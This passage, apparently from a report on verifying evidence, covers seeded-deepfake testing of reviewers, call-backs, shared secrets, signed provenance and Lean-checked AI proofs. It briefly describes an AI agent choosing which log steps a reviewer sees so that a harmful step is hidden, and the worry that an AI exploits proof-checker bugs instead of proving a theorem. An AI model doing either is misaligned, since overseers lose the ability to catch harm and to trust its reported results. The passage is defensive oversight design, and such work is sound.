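Measuring a reviewer's hit rate precisely takes many seeded fakes. If a reviewer catches 70 of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 79%. A reviewer would have to catch about 60 in a row to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5%. At 50 calls a day, with one in 100 seeded, seeing 60 fakes would take 120 working days. Most organisations will have to measure teams instead of individuals, or seed fakes more often.

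Frequent seeding also makes fakes less rare, which should make reviewers more willing to answer "fake". This helps as long as the seeding continues. If the organisation stops after the test, its staff will probably drift back towards approving everything, and the measured rates will no longer apply.

Seeded cases only show how reviewers handle the fakes someone thought to plant. An average over many generators, such as the DF26 average, can mislead because a fraudster can pick the generator that works best. For the hardest fakes in that set, a "genuine" verdict had a likelihood ratio of 0.98, so the clerk would need about 100 independent verdicts to reach a combined ratio of 0.2. The protocol should base its minimum on the hardest fake a fraudster could easily make.

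Seeding also requires someone to keep making new fakes and to intercept each one before an employee pays a false invoice or runs a harmful command. Cloning a real executive's voice requires the executive's consent. Managers should tell staff that seeded cases exist and shouldn't punish people for missing one. Otherwise, reviewers will put their effort into spotting the tests.

### Setting and enforcing the minimum

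An organisation can set a minimum viewing time by assigning time limits at random to seeded cases, plotting the results, and choosing the shortest time at which a verdict is strong enough for the decision. The same method works for picture size, sound quality or the number of log pages.

Sometimes no viewing time is long enough for one person to meet the required standard. Viewers of generated photographs reached a likelihood ratio of 0.23 after 20 seconds and did not do clearly better with unlimited time. If the payment requires a ratio of 0.2 or lower, a rule such as "look for at least 30 seconds" would make one person's check look careful without making it adequate.

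Software can enforce some minimums. It can record how long a call lasted, how many pixels the face covered and which files the reviewer opened, and accept a verdict only if these meet the standard. But opening a file does not prove that the reviewer read it, so the organisation still needs seeded cases to check whether reviewers are paying attention.

The reviewer should choose what to inspect. Six pixels were enough for the judge in the debate experiment only because an honest agent picked half of them. Suppose an AI agent takes 200 steps and one is harmful. A reviewer who reads 20 steps at random has a 10% chance of seeing it, but if the agent picks the 20, the chance may be zero. The reviewer could do better by first checking deletions, payments and connections to outside systems, then adding some random steps in case the harm is elsewhere. This requires access to the full record. On a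 video call, the reviewer can make an unexpected request so that the caller doesn't control everything the reviewer sees.

When the evidence is below the minimum, the verifier should record "cannot tell", and the protocol should specify what happens next. The payment is held until someone confirms it, or the agent's command doesn't run. This removes much of an impersonator's reason to create a bad connection. It also spares the clerk from accusing anyone. If every payment above $50,000 requires a call, the clerk can phone the chief executive without implying suspicion.

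Whoever takes over the case needs different evidence, so a supervisor should phone the executive instead of watching the same blurred clip.

The main drawback is delay, which can be serious if a supplier will stop work or a system is failing. The organisation can reduce the harm by paying a small part at once or giving a second person authority to confirm. If reviewers answer "cannot tell" too often, the people who handle those cases may become as hurried as the first reviewers were. A reviewer who always gives that answer also never approves a fake, but doesn't help decide any case. The organisation should therefore track how often reviewers answer "cannot tell" on seeded cases that contain enough evidence.

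### Call-backs, shared secrets and signatures

A call-back works only if the phone number comes from the organisation's own records, never from the caller or a recent email. Suppose fraudsters intercept 1% of call-backs, and real executives confirm 95% of genuine requests. A confirmation then has a likelihood ratio (fraud to genuine) of 0.01/0.95, or about 0.011, which provides as much evidence as nearly ten independent looks at the five-second videos.

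Call-backs fail if the fraudster has taken over the executive's phone number, changed the directory entry or persuaded the employee to dial a new number. They also can't stop a dishonest executive. For very large payments, an organisation could require confirmation from two people through different systems, since a stolen phone number would compromise only one of the confirmations.

A shared secret is a word or code that two people agree on in advance, preferably in person. An impersonator has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit code. If the real caller remembers it 80% of the time, a correct answer has a likelihood ratio (impersonator to real caller) of 0.0001/0.8, or about 0.0001. Leaks are a much bigger danger than guesses. If 2% of impersonators have learned the code, the ratio rises to about 0.025. A correct answer is then about 200 times weaker as evidence that the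 caller is real, but still far better than one look.

The caller has to give the code first, because an impersonator may try to trick the other person into revealing it. Anyone who overhears a code can also use it later, so a business should change it after each use. Families may find that impractical, and a frightened relative may forget the code. The answer is then "cannot tell", and the family can hang up and ring the relative's usual number.

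Signed provenance applies to files. A camera or editing program attaches a record of the file's origin and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the scene was real, since someone could point a signing camera at a screen playing a deepfake. Anyone who steals the key can sign any file.

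A missing signature is weak evidence of a fake until most genuine files have one. If 5% of genuine files have a signature and no fakes do, a missing one has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.95, or 1.05. If 99% of genuine files have one, the ratio is 1/0.01, or 100. The value of the check depends on how many honest people sign their files and on whether websites keep the signature when they compress or resize a file.

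### Proofs that a computer can check

For AI outputs such as programs and mathematical arguments, a computer can sometimes do nearly all the checking. Unlike a test, which covers one input, a proof can cover every possible input. People or AI systems write proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, in enough detail for a small program called the kernel to check every step.

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line, AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Reading one line a second would take about 4,700 hours and would be too fast to follow the argument closely. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers took about a day to certify the proof as correct.

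The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis went through four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, working from an exported copy so that malicious code in the original could not interfere. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists 175,187 modules and reports that one independent checker checked the full proof in about 28 minutes.

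Several checkers are better than one because any of them may contain a bug. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, writes that AI agents have become very effective at finding such bugs, including in Lean's own kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has not seen one do so unless asked to. The hope is that a bug in one checker is not in the others, which is also the reason for wanting reviewers with independent errors.

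Breitner responded to the bugs with con-leche, a checker with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Breitner's supervision. As de Moura notes, the software that turns con-leche into a running program might still contain a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, and a second tool proved that the translation follows the same method. A single bug is very unlikely to affect both versions.

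No number of proof checkers can catch a mistake in the statement being proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The statement they encode is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this false statement, but a different slip might produce one that is true and much easier to prove, and every checker would accept its proof.

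People therefore still have to read the statement, and the minimum evidence is the statement plus every definition it uses. For the Riemann hypothesis, those definitions were already in Mathlib. For an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the essential definitions run to about 5,600 lines, and Xena reports that nobody has yet claimed to have checked them all.

"Checked in Lean" may also refer to less than a paper's main result. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

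Such proofs now take much less time to produce. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic produced 13 million lines proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Checking the largest proofs still takes a powerful computer. The Xena post describes running out of memory while trying to compile that proof, then succeeding on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

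The method also works for some software. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translated cryptographic code already in use into Lean and had AI systems prove that it was correct. Lean's kernel checks every proof, so an AI mistake can't make a false claim pass. People must still check that the translation is faithful and that the written requirements cover what they care about. The method can't be used for many of the things overseers have to judge, such as whether a summary is misleading, because nobody has written the requirement precisely enough for a computer to check.
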